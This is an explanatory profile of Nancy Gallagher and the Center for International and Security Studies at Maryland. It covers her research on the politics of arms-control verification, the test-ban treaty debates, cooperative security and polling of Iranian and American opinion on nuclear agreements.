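# Nancy Gallagher and CISSM: research on arms control, verification and emerging technologies

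## Who is Nancy Gallagher, and what does CISSM do under her direction?

Nancy W. Gallagher is a political scientist who studies arms control, particularly how governments decide whether a rival is keeping its side of an agreement. She directs the Center for International and Security Studies at Maryland (CISSM), a research center in the University of Maryland's School of Public Policy, where she is also a research professor. People who disagree about an arms agreement often debate technical questions, such as how small an explosion instruments can detect or how many missiles a cheater could hide. Gallagher has argued for more than three decades that their answers depend on prior beliefs about politics, such as what nuclear weapons are good for and what the other side wants, and that technical analysis cannot resolve disagreements over those beliefs.

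Gallagher uses the term "arms control" a little more broadly than most people, who take it to mean treaties that cap or ban weapons. In *Re-thinking the Unthinkable* (2015), she defines it as any cooperative constraint on security-related capabilities or behavior among sovereign states that have both common and competing interests. This includes informal understandings between rivals and rules about computer networks or satellites. Verification means gathering and judging information on whether the parties to an agreement are keeping it. She is most interested in the judging. A satellite can photograph a truck leaving a missile plant, but someone still has to decide whether the truck amounts to a violation and how much it matters. She favors cooperative security, in which rivals rely less on threats and reassure one another through agreed, equitable rules and openness about what they are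 doing.

### From the test ban to Maryland

Gallagher earned a history degree from Carleton College in 1983, taught secondary school for two years, and then earned a doctorate in political science at the University of Illinois in 1990. Her dissertation, *The politics of verification and the control of nuclear tests, 1945-1980*, traced attempts to ban nuclear testing from the first proposals for international control of atomic energy to the Reagan administration's announcement that a test ban was not a priority, even if inspectors could verify one satisfactorily. She wanted to know why negotiators agree on verification for some accords but not others, and what makes those arrangements last.

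Gallagher's dissertation treated disputes over verification as a political problem in their own right, whereas earlier writers, she argued, had treated them as a by-product of other disputes. The problem arises partly because no authority above states can rule on who is cheating, so they must judge each other, and partly because the players use verification arguments to get the security outcome they already wanted. Agreement came when the key governments and domestic groups wanted an accord and thought the drawbacks of workable verification were acceptable. Negotiations failed because the superpowers favored adversarial forms of verification, which increased the pressure to cheat or spy, and because opponents of any significant accord deliberately made the real difficulties worse. She proposed designing verification to reassure as well as deter, and having the parties make more of the decisions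 jointly. Her evidence came from one long negotiation, mostly between two countries, so the dissertation could not show how far the pattern extends to other weapons.

Gallagher taught government at Wesleyan University from 1990 to 1999. In 1999, Johns Hopkins University Press published *The Politics of Verification*, her book on the subject of her dissertation. According to her curriculum vitae dated April 22, 2026 (Gallagher, 2026), she worked on arms control from 1998 to 2000 as a foreign affairs officer and scholar-in-residence, first at the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency and then at the State Department, which absorbed the agency.

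Gallagher had studied failed versions of what became the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT). The treaty bans all nuclear explosions, whether for weapons or civil purposes. It takes effect only when all 44 states named in its text have ratified it, and several have not, including the United States and China. The US Senate voted against ratification in October 1999, after a debate in which verification was one of the main points of dispute.

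In 2000 Gallagher became executive director of the task force supporting General John Shalikashvili, President Clinton's special advisor for reexamining the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT). She lists herself as the primary author of the task force's January 2001 report, which favored ratification. CISSM's profile of her says the job involved helping to build bipartisan support for the treaty. She therefore took part in the dispute she studies, which is relevant when reading her accounts of the opponents' motives. She later contributed a chapter on verification and cooperative security to *Verification Yearbook 2002*, published by the London research organization VERTIC. Oliver Meier's chapter on the CTBT in the same volume is subtitled "technical progress versus political stasis", which is close to her own diagnosis.

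Gallagher joined CISSM in 2001 as associate director for research and held that post until 2015, when she became interim director. She became director in 2017, though the center dates her leadership from 2015. Her CV gives no end date for the directorship, and the university still lists her as director.

### The center she inherited

Catherine McArdle Kelleher, a scholar of European security who also served in government, founded CISSM in 1987. According to CISSM's *About Center for International and Security Studies at Maryland*, I. M. Destler directed it from 1991 to 1999 and John Steinbruner from 1999 to 2015. Kelleher also founded Women in International Security, a professional network. Gallagher first came to Maryland on a fellowship from that network, for the 1995–96 academic year.

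Steinbruner is the predecessor who matters most for understanding Gallagher's current work. He ran foreign policy studies at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, from 1978 to 1996. As Kimball recalled in *In Memoriam* (2015), Steinbruner's early work there drew attention to a practical weakness in deterrence, which was how easily an attack could disable the systems leaders use to command nuclear forces. Later, he and his colleague Bruce Blair publicized the danger of launch-on-warning, the practice of preparing to fire before enemy warheads land, which leaves little time to discover that the warning was false.

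Steinbruner's best-known idea, cooperative security, came out of the Soviet collapse. In November 1991 the president of the Carnegie Corporation, a New York foundation, called Steinbruner and two future secretaries of defense, Ashton Carter and William Perry, to a private meeting. The Stimson Center's *John D. Steinbruner, 1941-2015* (2015) traces to that meeting the coalition behind Cooperative Threat Reduction, the program through which the United States helped former Soviet states secure and dismantle their weapons. The group feared that a failing Soviet state might lose control of its arsenal, and thought threats would do little to prevent that. In 1992 the three men published *A New Concept of Cooperative Security*. Many strategists who had built careers on deterrence and containment dismissed the idea as naive.

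Steinbruner brought this program to Maryland in 1999, along with foundation support and ties to Russia. He started a joint teaching program with the Institute of U.S. and Canada Studies in Moscow, part of the Russian Academy of Sciences, according to the University of Maryland School of Public Policy's *CISSM and SPP launch student support fund*. He and Gallagher wrote together for more than a decade, producing an article on global security in 2004 and then reports on oversight of dangerous pathogens (2007, with other co-authors), rules for space (2008) and accounting for nuclear materials (2014, with other co-authors). Steinbruner died in April 2015.

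The dates suggest that Gallagher was not Steinbruner's disciple. She made her central claim about verification in 1990, eleven years before she joined him, and her dissertation had also called for reassurance and joint decisions. Her claim does sound very like his habit, as the School of Public Policy remembers it, of pressing people to rethink the assumptions beneath their analysis. He seems to have given her a larger framework for her ideas, and an institution. Most of the evidence of his influence comes from obituaries by friends and allies, including Kimball's in the journal of the Arms Control Association, whose board Steinbruner had chaired. The obituaries are good evidence for what he did, but weaker evidence for how much it changed.

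### Research lines and money

CISSM now groups its research under four themes: human security and civil conflict; governance involving governments, international organizations and civil society; the risks of dual-use technology; and the mix of competition and cooperation between rival powers. Dual-use technology has both beneficial and dangerous applications, and the center's examples range from nuclear and cyber systems to artificial intelligence.

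Gallagher's projects fall mostly under the last two themes. They include work on nuclear risk, US-Russian relations, space, cyber risk, trade controls and military AI, as well as surveys of Iranian public opinion since 2014. The grants she lists from 2015 onward give a rough idea of the balance among these topics.

| Year | Funder | Subject | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Carnegie Corporation | US-Russia security relations | $500,000 |
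| 2015 | University of Maryland | Crowd-sourced database of space objects | $50,000 |
| 2016 | Cabinet Secretariat of Japan | Cyber risk at the Tokyo Olympics | $140,000 |
| 2016 | Laboratory for Telecommunications Sciences | Sharing cyber information between governments | $150,000 |
| 2016 | Nuclear Threat Initiative | Scoping study on governing global challenges | $48,817 |
| 2017 | Carnegie Corporation | US-Russia security relations | $500,000 |
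| 2017 | MacArthur Foundation | Nuclear security and energy | $396,000 |
| 2017 | University of Maryland | Cyber risk assessment | $300,000 |
| 2019 | Carnegie Corporation | US-Russia security relations | $400,000 |
| 2024 | Carnegie Corporation | US-Russia security relations | $315,000 |
| 2024 | US State Department | Guidance for military uses of AI | $160,817 |

These total about $2.96 million, well over half of it from the four Carnegie grants for Russia work. Cyber projects account for another $590,000. The AI contract is small by comparison, and it is a recent addition to a program that is still mainly about nuclear weapons and Russia.

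Foundations gave more during the years with Steinbruner. MacArthur gave $2.45 million between 2004 and 2011 for a program on advanced methods of cooperative security, and Carnegie gave just over $2 million between 2004 and 2015 for the work with the Moscow institute. He and Gallagher led both projects together. The comparison is rough, because Gallagher labels her list a selection. The list also leaves out commissioned work, such as the study of trade controls that she and three colleagues wrote for the Department of Defense in 2023, and funds raised by other faculty members at the center.

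The Russia project has had to change its aims. The center's project page, CISSM's *How can the United States and Russia build a more constructive, cooperative...*, describes more than fifteen years of exchanges and dialogues with the Moscow institute, and counts them among the longest-lasting channels still open between the two countries. The researchers now look for subjects they can separate from the war in Ukraine: strategic stability (roughly, whether nuclear rivals have little incentive to strike first, escalate or race), the military effects of cyber and space operations, and how climate change may affect nuclear arsenals. The claim to have kept a channel open is modest and plausible, but it is much harder to know whether the talks have influenced either government.

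### Students, co-authors and colleagues

Gallagher's CV lists sixteen doctorates completed under her supervision from 2007 to 2025. Eight of the sixteen graduates also appear there as her co-authors, on work that covers nearly every line of her research. Stacy Okutani worked on the pathogens report, Jonas Siegel on nuclear materials, Jaganath Sankaran on space, Charles Harry on cyber risk, and Lindsay Rand and Naoko Aoki on trade controls. Ebrahim Mohseni co-authored the Iran surveys, and Kevin Jones co-authored a poll on faith and public policy. Some of them wrote with her before finishing their degrees, including Siegel, who co-authored the 2014 report eight years before completing his doctorate.

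The graduate course that Gallagher outlined in *Readings in Cooperative Security, Arms Control, and Nonproliferation Policy* (2021) follows CISSM's research agenda and assigns the center's studies throughout. It starts from what she calls the central dilemma of the nuclear age: how to get the benefits of an extraordinarily powerful technology while avoiding its risks, when no state can control its spread or protect itself alone. Students then apply this question to space, cyber and biology, and each writes an original 5,000-word policy paper. The reading list also includes other viewpoints, such as John Bolton's attack on global governance and a speech by Marshall Billingslea, who was President Trump's arms control envoy. Gallagher grades papers partly on whether they weigh counter-arguments.

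Gallagher is the sole author of *The Politics of Verification*, *Re-thinking the Unthinkable* and a 2021 chapter on Chinese views of arms control. The argument about political assumptions rests on these three works. Nearly all of her more empirical and technical work is co-authored, including the five monographs that CISSM credits to her, the Iran reports and every academic article she lists after 2015. The cyber risk framework, which received an invention award from the university, is as much Harry's work as hers.

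Gallagher directs CISSM, but some of its research is entirely the work of her colleagues. In 2023, a team led by the research director, David Backer, won more than $860,000 to forecast acute malnutrition and famine, according to CISSM (2023). That is more than any single grant since 2015 on Gallagher's own list. Michael Woldemariam, who studies civil conflict in Africa, and Joshua Shifrinson, who studies great-power competition, joined as senior fellows in 2022, according to CISSM's *Spring/Summer 2022 Newsletter* (2022). Harry now runs a neighboring center on technology governance, which launched a public database of cyber events with CISSM, as CISSM's *Fall 2021 Newsletter* (2021) reported.

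Gallagher's fullest statement of her own position is an unfinished two-volume book, *Strategic Logics for Arms Control*, which she lists as work in progress. The first volume covers "the first nuclear age", and in the second she proposes to reinvent arms control for the present century. The 2015 article gives a fair idea of what she means by a strategic logic, which is a connected set of beliefs about what the main threats are, how cooperation could reduce them, how to handle verification and suspected violations, and where the first cooperative steps ought to lead. She identifies four such logics in American Cold War policy.

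## Why does she think technical analysis cannot settle arms-control disputes?

Negotiators and legislators ask how much verification is enough for almost every arms agreement. The physicist Allan Krass, in a 1985 book for the Stockholm research institute SIPRI, concluded that the question has no general answer and that the parties have to negotiate an answer for each agreement. He also warned that states, like people, tend to use evidence to reinforce attitudes they already hold. Gallagher took up the question in a 1996 talk at Sandia National Laboratories and a 1997 article, both subtitled "Why 'How Much?' Is Not Enough", and then in *The Politics of Verification* (1999).

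Krass had already covered some of this ground, but Gallagher put more weight on whose approval is needed. A verification scheme must satisfy the other government as well as legislators, generals and officials at home, who may want different things from it. According to the summary in BooksCloud's listing, her book *The Politics of Verification* traces how coalitions slowly formed across these divisions, and concludes that the end of the Cold War did not settle how much verification is appropriate, or what kind. Opponents of arms control can easily exploit this disagreement by demanding inspections that the other side is sure to refuse, and then blaming it for refusing.

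### Test-ban talks from Eisenhower to Clinton

Both superpowers did something like this early on. *Roundtable 13-9* (2022), by Wirtz, Gallagher and colleagues, reviews a book on arms control. In it, Gallagher describes the nuclear talks of 1945 to 1958 as public relations. Each government took a position that sounded reasonable but that it could count on the other to reject. American negotiators refused to accept limits until inspections had proved "foolproof". Soviet negotiators refused to admit inspectors until relations improved, because they feared the United States would use the information to plan a surprise attack, as Germany had in 1941.

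Eisenhower began the American effort to ban nuclear testing. Kennedy could not get agreement on how to verify a ban on underground tests, so in 1963 he settled for a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and underwater. In the mid-1970s the superpowers signed two treaties limiting underground explosions to 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb, but the Senate did not approve them until 1990. Negotiators completed the CTBT in 1996, under Clinton.

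Van Der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The politics of verification*, examined the talks of 1982 to 1990 that gave the two 1970s treaties new verification procedures. They found that people could misuse technical arguments to promote a political agenda, which is also Gallagher's view. But they also found that the talks changed attitudes about Soviet compliance. So technical work can shift political beliefs, at least when governments do it together and relations are already improving. Gallagher's call for joint decisions on verification is consistent with this, but the finding counts against any strong version of her claim.

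In 2001, the American Political Science Association published a review of her book and Lisa Baglione's *To Agree or Not to Agree*. The reviewer regretted that political scientists had lost interest in nuclear arms control, and called US-Soviet cooperation a useful laboratory for testing theories. A theory like Gallagher's needs such testing because anyone can misuse it to dismiss a technical objection as political. Showing that an objection is politically motivated requires evidence of the motive besides the objection itself.

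### Two standards and one set of numbers

By the 1960s American officials had stopped demanding "foolproof" verification and accepted adequate verification. Monitoring was adequate if it would deter militarily significant violations or detect them in time to respond. Satellites and other national instruments could do most of this monitoring from outside Soviet territory. The Reagan administration demanded effective verification, under which even low-level cheating matters, and insisted on inspections inside the Soviet Union. Its officials thought small violations could give the Soviets a military or political advantage. They also thought a president would need convincing evidence quickly to win support in Congress for a strong response.

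The choice between these standards depends on what one believes about nuclear war. A few hidden weapons change little if neither side can win such a war, but they may matter a great deal if Soviet leaders will exploit any edge. People who demand strict verification are not always trying to block a treaty. In *Wellen and Ford*, an exchange on verification, the conservative case is that nobody would worry much about the weapons of a country with good intentions. The treaties worth having are therefore with countries one distrusts, and those need strict verification.

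People can agree on the numbers and still disagree about a treaty. In an invented example, monitors detect each small nuclear test with probability 0.7, independently of the others. A single test escapes detection 30% of the time, and three tests all escape 2.7% of the time (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3). Senator Adams thinks a cheater needs three tests to learn anything useful, so she sees a 97.3% chance of exposing a serious program. Senator Baker thinks one test could be enough, so he sees a 30% chance of missing it.

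Weapons designers could narrow that disagreement, but even if they persuaded Baker that a cheater needs three tests, the senators would still have to judge whether the risk of exposure would deter a government. Let G be what the cheater gains if all three tests escape detection, and L what it loses if monitors catch any of them. The expected gain from cheating exceeds the expected loss when 0.027G is greater than 0.973L, or when G is more than about 36 times L. If exposure would bring heavy sanctions, L is large and few governments would take the risk. If other countries would argue about the evidence and then do nothing, L is close to zero and cheating is worthwhile even at this detection rate. A seismologist cannot determine L, because it depends on alliances, domestic politics and how much the cheating government values its reputation.

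However, assuming that the tests are independent makes the treaty look more effective than it probably is. A method of muffling explosions that works once will probably work again, and in the worst case all three tests would escape detection 30% of the time, about 11 times as often as if they were independent. How closely the outcomes are linked is a technical question. Gallagher argues convincingly that technical analysis alone cannot settle these disputes, but the technical figures still matter.

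### The 1999 vote and the Shalikashvili report

In October 1999, 48 senators voted for the CTBT, 19 fewer than the 67 it needed. The public debate was about whether the United States could keep its warheads reliable without testing them, and whether other countries could test in secret. Gallagher argued in 2015 that much of the opposition had other causes. Some Republicans, she wrote, would have supported the same treaty from a Republican president, and other opponents privately wanted the United States to be free to test again. She offered no source for these motives. Also, two days before the vote, 62 senators had signed a letter asking their leaders to postpone the treaty until the next Congress, which suggests that many of them were not eager to defeat it.

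Clinton then asked General Shalikashvili to find out what would change senators' minds. The resulting report, *Findings and Recommendations Concerning the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (Shalikashvili 2001), had Gallagher as its primary author. It is much more diplomatic than her later account and treats the senators' objections as questions that deserve answers.

According to Shalikashvili, the treaty's international monitoring network, once complete, would have at least a 90% chance of detecting a 500-ton explosion on any continent at three seismic stations. At the historic test sites in the northern hemisphere, it could detect 200-ton explosions with the same likelihood. A country testing in secret could muffle the explosion in a large underground cavity, which might reduce the seismic signal by a factor of 70 in ideal conditions. But if scientific stations were nearby, it should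 expect a factor of only 10 to 30. Even under worst-case assumptions, an experienced country was unlikely to hide a test above one or two kilotons.

Shalikashvili then argued that tests small and rare enough to escape detection would not let Russia or China build new weapons that could undermine the American deterrent. Here he was applying the adequate standard, so a senator who held the effective standard could accept all his figures and still vote against the treaty.

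Shalikashvili recommended continuing the US moratorium on testing, appointing a deputy national security advisor for non-proliferation, and giving monitoring more money and higher intelligence priority. For the warheads, he wanted closer surveillance, a multi-year budget, repairs to the production complex and outside scientific advisers. As the main concession to doubters, the administration and the Senate would jointly review the treaty ten years after ratification and every ten years after that. If serious doubts remained, the president would be prepared to withdraw.

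Shalikashvili's report did not persuade the treaty's opponents. Spring (2001), in *The Shalikashvili Report on the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty*, written for the conservative Heritage Foundation, gave eight reasons to ignore Shalikashvili's report, all concerning the American arsenal. He also called the treaty unverifiable, but better seismology could not have answered any of these eight reasons. This supports Gallagher's view that the argument over detection was not the real one. However, Spring was open about his motive. He said that the United States would need new warheads and would have to test them.

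Some of his case was also technical. He wrote that by 1987 the United States had tested a third of its stockpiled weapons after deployment to resolve problems, and that explosive testing had revealed the problem in 75% of those cases. Shalikashvili could reply that the directors of the three weapons laboratories agreed that the stockpile was safe and reliable and needed no tests at the time. Neither fact shows what will happen to a warhead in fifty years, so each side had to decide how much uncertainty to accept, and in exchange for what.

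The report reached Washington when the incoming Bush administration was already arguing for national missile defense and against certain arms control measures, according to the Nautilus Institute's *NAPSNET Weekly FLASH Update 12 January, 2001* (2001). The administration did not seek ratification of the test ban treaty. Obama promised to seek it, and *The Case for U.S. Ratification of the CTBT* (2009) advised his supporters to win over senators who did not share his hope of abolishing nuclear weapons. He never brought the treaty to a vote. In 2009 a twelve-member commission on nuclear strategy agreed on every recommendation except the one about the test ban, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *CTBT Back in the Spotlight* reported. The commission's chairman, William Perry, favored ratification, but its vice chairman, James Schlesinger, did not.

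Better monitoring has therefore not visibly changed any votes on the CTBT. The network later recorded all six North Korean tests between 2006 and 2017, but the Senate has not voted on the treaty again, so there has been no direct test of whether these detections would change votes. The best available evidence is the 2009 split among twelve people who could study the same material and had agreed on everything else.

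Support for the treaty has since weakened. Russia withdrew its ratification in November 2023, so nine of the 44 states that must ratify the treaty before it can take effect have not done so. In October 2025 President Trump said he had ordered nuclear testing to begin "on an equal basis" with other countries, though his energy secretary said the planned tests would not involve nuclear explosions.

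### The trouble with strategic stability

In *Re-thinking the Unthinkable*, Gallagher extends the argument from verification to the purpose of arms control. Supporters of arms control usually say it serves strategic stability, an idea American strategists borrowed from physics. They pictured deterrence as an equilibrium and asked which forces and agreements would help the superpowers return to a wary peace after a shock. Gallagher objects that answering that question requires political assumptions, and that American policymakers have used two incompatible sets.

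Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin set out the older approach to arms control in *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961). Each superpower could destroy the other, so they shared an overriding interest in avoiding all-out war. Schelling and Halperin thought the risk of war depended more on what kinds of weapons each side had than on who had more. If each side's forces and communications could survive an attack, neither side would gain by striking first or need to fire in a hurry. Modest agreements could protect that condition, and verification needed only to be adequate. They treated a suspected violation as a reason to negotiate further about what the rules meant and why someone might be breaking them.

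Reagan's officials started from the belief that Soviet leaders were aggressive and ready to fight a nuclear war. They therefore thought that stability required American superiority and that even a small shift in Moscow's favor was dangerous. Some wanted no agreements. Others, including Reagan, wanted agreements that cut Soviet advantages and left American ones alone, a logic Gallagher calls "Arms Control for American Advantage".

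The two logics lead to opposite conclusions about missile defense. Schelling's school considers a partial shield destabilizing because it might stop the few missiles that survive a first strike, which makes striking first more tempting. Reagan's advisers thought even a partial shield was stabilizing because a Soviet planner could no longer be sure an attack would work. Engineers' estimates of how many warheads an interceptor would stop therefore cannot settle whether building it makes war less likely.

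Washington, Moscow and Beijing have the same problem with each other. American officials have insisted that missile defense is stabilizing, while Russian officials have insisted that it is destabilizing. Russia still wanted guarantees about the future when the Obama administration canceled part of its planned European system in 2013. Gallagher explains that Moscow saw the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty as American acceptance of the Soviet Union as a political equal. The United States left that treaty in 2002. New Paradigms Forum's *Leveraging Strength into Peace* takes the opposing view that North Korea's missiles drove the withdrawal and that the withdrawal had a fairly modest effect on arms control.

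In 2015, Gallagher described how China's leaders kept a small retaliatory force and promised not to use it first. American officials asked them for transparency, but the Chinese feared that revealing the number and location of their weapons would tempt the United States to try to destroy them all. They saw American conventional superiority as the main source of instability in Asia. Each country's reasoning is consistent, so each tends to regard the others as either confused or dishonest. China has since been enlarging its arsenal, which makes it harder to cite as a model of restraint. In the 2022 roundtable, Gallagher answered that there was no hard evidence that China or Russia was trying to match or surpass American capabilities, and that both were protecting their ability to retaliate.

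Her better evidence about China comes from the test ban, for which she cites her own 2021 chapter on Chinese arms control. China made significant concessions to complete the CTBT, although a ban would hurt it more than countries that had done more testing. It agreed to host monitoring stations and accepted inspection rules that met American requirements. She attributes these concessions to a belief in Beijing that the United States and Russia were moving toward small arsenals like China's.

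### Bull's alternative, and cooperative security

Gallagher prefers to start from Hedley Bull, an Australian scholar who wrote about arms control at the same time as Schelling. Bull agreed that avoiding nuclear war came first, but he thought the larger task was to strengthen order among states, which he believed rested on the balance of power, law, diplomacy, war and management by the great powers. Analysts of strategic stability look mainly at the balance of power and the risk of war. Bull also asked whether an agreement strengthened law and diplomacy, and whether weaker states would think it fair. If they did not, they would evade or overturn it when they could.

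The direct military effect of a test ban might be modest, since the superpowers already had large arsenals and a new nuclear state could trust a simple bomb without testing it. Bull still strongly supported a ban because it would give non-nuclear states a rule they cared about. He was less impressed by transparency, and ridiculed the American doctrine that a world without secrets is a safe one, because secrecy was one of the Soviet Union's main military assets and satellite photography took it away.

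Bull also thought Americans paid too much attention to verification, and Gallagher agrees. Both care more about compliance management, which is everything the parties do to keep an agreement working, including responding to suspected violations. States mostly comply because an agreement suits them, and evidence of cheating is useless to governments that cannot agree on a response. In the example of the two senators, Bull would have spent less effort on the 0.7 and more on L.

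Gallagher's updated version is cooperative security, which relies on equitable rules and mutual reassurance. States would handle compliance problems much as a regulator does, and would start small and build stronger institutions over time. She contrasts this with stability analysis, which she thinks gets stuck because countries define stability differently. Her approach has the same problem, because countries also define fairness differently. Equal limits on warheads seem fair to officials in Washington but not to those in Moscow, who want American missile defenses and conventional weapons to count. Gallagher would have them discuss this disagreement openly, which might be more productive than another meeting about stability.

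Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine also weakened one of her premises. She wrote in 2015 that other dangers, such as the misuse of powerful technologies, had dwarfed fears of deliberate, large-scale territorial aggression.

Cooperative security is supposed to create trust, but it can begin with very little. Gallagher (2011), in *International Security on the Road to Nuclear Zero*, suggested some first steps. The United States could rule out testing and using space-based missile interceptors, alone if necessary, and allies could invite outsiders to assess regional threats with them. But steps that a president can take alone are easy to reverse, so they reassure a rival only a little, as the canceled European system showed. A binding limit would reassure a rival more, but it would need the votes of 67 senators.

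### Cooper's route, and the end of New START

David Cooper, a former Pentagon official, offers a different way to win over those senators. His *Arms Control for the Third Nuclear Age* (2021) defends arms control as a way to stabilize deterrence among the United States, Russia and China. He expects neither rival to accept good terms unless the United States first builds up its forces, as Reagan did. He calls this approach "arms racing to arms control". Jeffrey Larsen praised the book highly, but Thomas Mahnken doubted that the present competition is an arms race, and James Wirtz suspected that the countries would have to go through the buildup before they were ready to negotiate.

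Gallagher's review is the most critical. She argues that Cooper combines Schelling's goal, in which both sides keep the ability to retaliate, with Reagan's method, which threatens that ability. She also disputes his history, which relies on interviews with dozens of former officials who believed Reagan's buildup had led Moscow to negotiate. Gallagher cites Pavel Podvig's study of declassified Soviet documents, which found that Reagan's missile defense program made it harder for Mikhail Gorbachev to pursue the arms control he already wanted. Soviet documents are better evidence of Soviet motives than officials' memories of their own success, and Cooper concedes that there is no definitive proof. Gallagher adds that Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping are unlike Gorbachev.

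Cooper still has a point about the Senate. Gallagher herself says that all the nuclear accords negotiated around the end of the Cold War fit Reagan's logic better than Schelling's, and those treaties won ratification. Her best example of cooperation on more equal terms is the CTBT, which the Senate rejected. Cooper's approach looks more likely to win Senate votes, while Gallagher's looks more likely to interest Russia and China. An agreement needs both. In *No Losers*, Perkovich partly blames arms control's decline on domestic politics that punish compromise.

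The Obama administration negotiated New START, the 2010 treaty that limited deployed American and Russian strategic weapons, on terms close to Reagan's, with intrusive verification and no limits on missile defense. Even so, twice as many Republican senators voted against it as for it. Gallagher concluded in 2015 that Russia would probably refuse any further treaty the Senate would ratify. New START expired on February 5, 2026, without a successor. That fits her prediction, although the war in Ukraine might have prevented a new treaty by itself.

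On the day New START expired, speakers at the Quincy Institute's *Extending New START and Revitalizing Great Power Nuclear Cooperation* panel discussed reports that the United States and Russia might informally keep to its limits for six months. Thomas Countryman, a former senior arms control official, called the treaty legally dead but welcomed an informal deal. Ariel Petrovics, a research scholar at CISSM, pointed out that many earlier agreements came at the height of Cold War tension, so the two countries need not be friends first. Pavel Devyatkin cited a poll in which 85% of Trump voters wanted the president to accept Russia's offer to keep the limits for another year. Gallagher has long argued that a small, determined minority can block treaties because most Americans are not paying attention. The poll suggests that she is right about what the public would accept, but it does not suggest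 that many people would base their vote on the issue.

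## What do her surveys show about nuclear diplomacy with Iran?

Since 2014 Gallagher has surveyed Iranians and Americans to find out what kind of nuclear agreement they would accept. Most of this work concerns the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), which Iran reached in July 2015 with the United States, the other permanent members of the UN Security Council, and Germany.

The JCPOA temporarily limited Iran's uranium enrichment, which can produce reactor fuel or, if taken much further, material for bombs. For 15 years Iran would enrich to no more than 3.67%, far below the roughly 90% that bomb designers prefer, and keep no more than 300 kilograms of enriched uranium. For ten years it would enrich with only about 5,000 of its oldest centrifuges. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) would monitor the enrichment plants continuously and track uranium and centrifuge production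 for 20 to 25 years. Its inspectors could also ask to visit other sites, including military ones, and Iran could delay them for at most 24 days. In return, the other parties accepted Iranian enrichment and lifted their nuclear-related sanctions.

President Trump withdrew the United States from the nuclear deal in May 2018 and reimposed sanctions, although inspectors were reporting that Iran was keeping to the deal's main limits. A year later Iran began to exceed them, and by 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60%. In June 2025 Israel and then the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites during the Twelve-Day War.

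### How the team polls Iranians

Gallagher designs and analyzes the Iranian surveys with Ebrahim Mohseni, her former student, and the opinion researcher Clay Ramsay. The University of Tehran's polling center worked with them on the first two surveys. IranPoll, a private company based in Toronto, has done the interviewing since August 2015.

The company dials random landline numbers in all 31 provinces, and the interviewer picks one adult at random from each household. Each survey reaches about 1,000 people, which gives a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. In the 2025 survey the response rate was 50%.

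According to CISSM's *Methodological Note* (2026), the team called a quarter of its March 2023 sample on mobile phones to test whether landline surveys were missing younger and more critical Iranians. It found only two minor differences between the mobile and landline groups.

### What Iranians said they would accept

Most Iranians supported the nuclear deal when it was new. In May 2015, 57% supported an outline of it and 15% opposed it, according to IranPoll's *Majority of Iranian public approves pursuing agreement on nuclear program*. In August, 76% approved of the JCPOA itself and 20% did not, according to *Iranian Public Opinion on the Nuclear Agreement* (Mohseni, Gallagher and Ramsay, 2015). But 59% wrongly thought that all US sanctions would eventually end, and 61% wrongly thought that inspectors could never enter military sites. People with these misconceptions were more likely to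 approve, so the 76% somewhat overstates support for the actual terms, though about half or more of the better-informed respondents also approved.

Opinion hardened as the United States renewed sanctions under its "maximum pressure" policy. In 2019, CISSM found that 59% of respondents wanted Iran to leave the deal too, and 74% supported the government's new policy of gradually exceeding some of its limits. Three-quarters said Iran should not end enrichment even if the United States promised sanctions relief. These answers were close to official policy, and the surveys cannot show whether the public was constraining its leaders or following them.

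Support for nuclear weapons later rose. Since 2009, the team has asked Iranians whether their country should develop both atomic bombs and nuclear power, only nuclear power, or neither. The share choosing both was 36% in July 2022 and 47% in October 2024, after Iran and Israel had attacked each other's territory. The October 2024 survey was the last of three used in CISSM's *Iranian Public Opinion in the Early Days of the Pezeshkian Administration*, published in May 2025. In the same survey, 80% said they would want Iran to rebuild its nuclear program if the United States attacked it.

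The next survey, conducted in September and October 2025, came after such an attack. In *Iranian Public Opinion Soon After the Twelve-Day War*, Gallagher, Mohseni and Ramsay (2025) reported that 51% of respondents now wanted nuclear weapons as well as nuclear power. They call this a slim majority, but the margin of error is 3.1 points, so the true share could be slightly under half. The 15-point rise since 2022 is far too large to be sampling error. In the same survey, 84% wanted to rebuild or expand the nuclear program, and 75% thought Trump had used the pre-war negotiations to buy time while Israel and the United States prepared to attack.

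Interviewers then asked people to imagine new negotiations and to judge possible US demands "in return for the lifting of sanctions on Iran".

| Possible US demand | Acceptable | Depends on the rest of the deal | Unacceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits and transparency like the JCPOA's, with an end date | 21% | 56% | 21% |
| Ending support for groups such as Hamas and Hezbollah | 15% | 34% | 47% |
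| Making the nuclear limits permanent | 7% | 33% | 57% |
| Permanently ending uranium enrichment | 4% | 20% | 75% |
| Cutting missile range from over 2,000 km to about 500 km | 2% | 12% | 83% |

Seventy-seven percent of respondents were at least open to another temporary deal, but most of those said it would depend on the other terms. Eighty-three percent said an agreement must include sanctions relief that clearly improved living conditions, and 71% doubted that the United States would keep its side of a deal.

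Even among respondents who favored nuclear weapons, 62% were open to JCPOA-style limits, and 56% supported a regional consortium whose members would give up nuclear weapons, share enrichment facilities and verify one another's compliance. Gallagher and her colleagues suggest that some people say they want a bomb to gain bargaining leverage, or would feel less need for one if Iran were safer. Both explanations are plausible, but the researchers did not ask respondents for their reasons.

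### What Americans said after hearing both sides

Gallagher also worked on the Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Negotiations with Iran* (2014), which used a policymaking simulation, in which ordinary people get a briefing and then make a decision that politicians face. From June 28 to July 7, 748 adults learned about the negotiations and weighed arguments for and against two options. The margin of error was 3.9 points after adjustment for the sample design.

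CISSM reported that 61% of respondents chose the first option, a deal that limited enrichment and added intrusive inspections in exchange for some sanctions relief. Support was 62% among Republicans, 65% among Democrats and 51% among independents. According to The Iran Primer, 35% chose the second option, which was to stop negotiating and increase sanctions until Iran gave up enrichment.

A second simulation, *Assessing the Iran Deal* (2015), tested the finished agreement against strong criticisms and several alternatives. This time 55% wanted Congress to approve it, while 23% preferred more sanctions, 14% new negotiations and 7% military threats.

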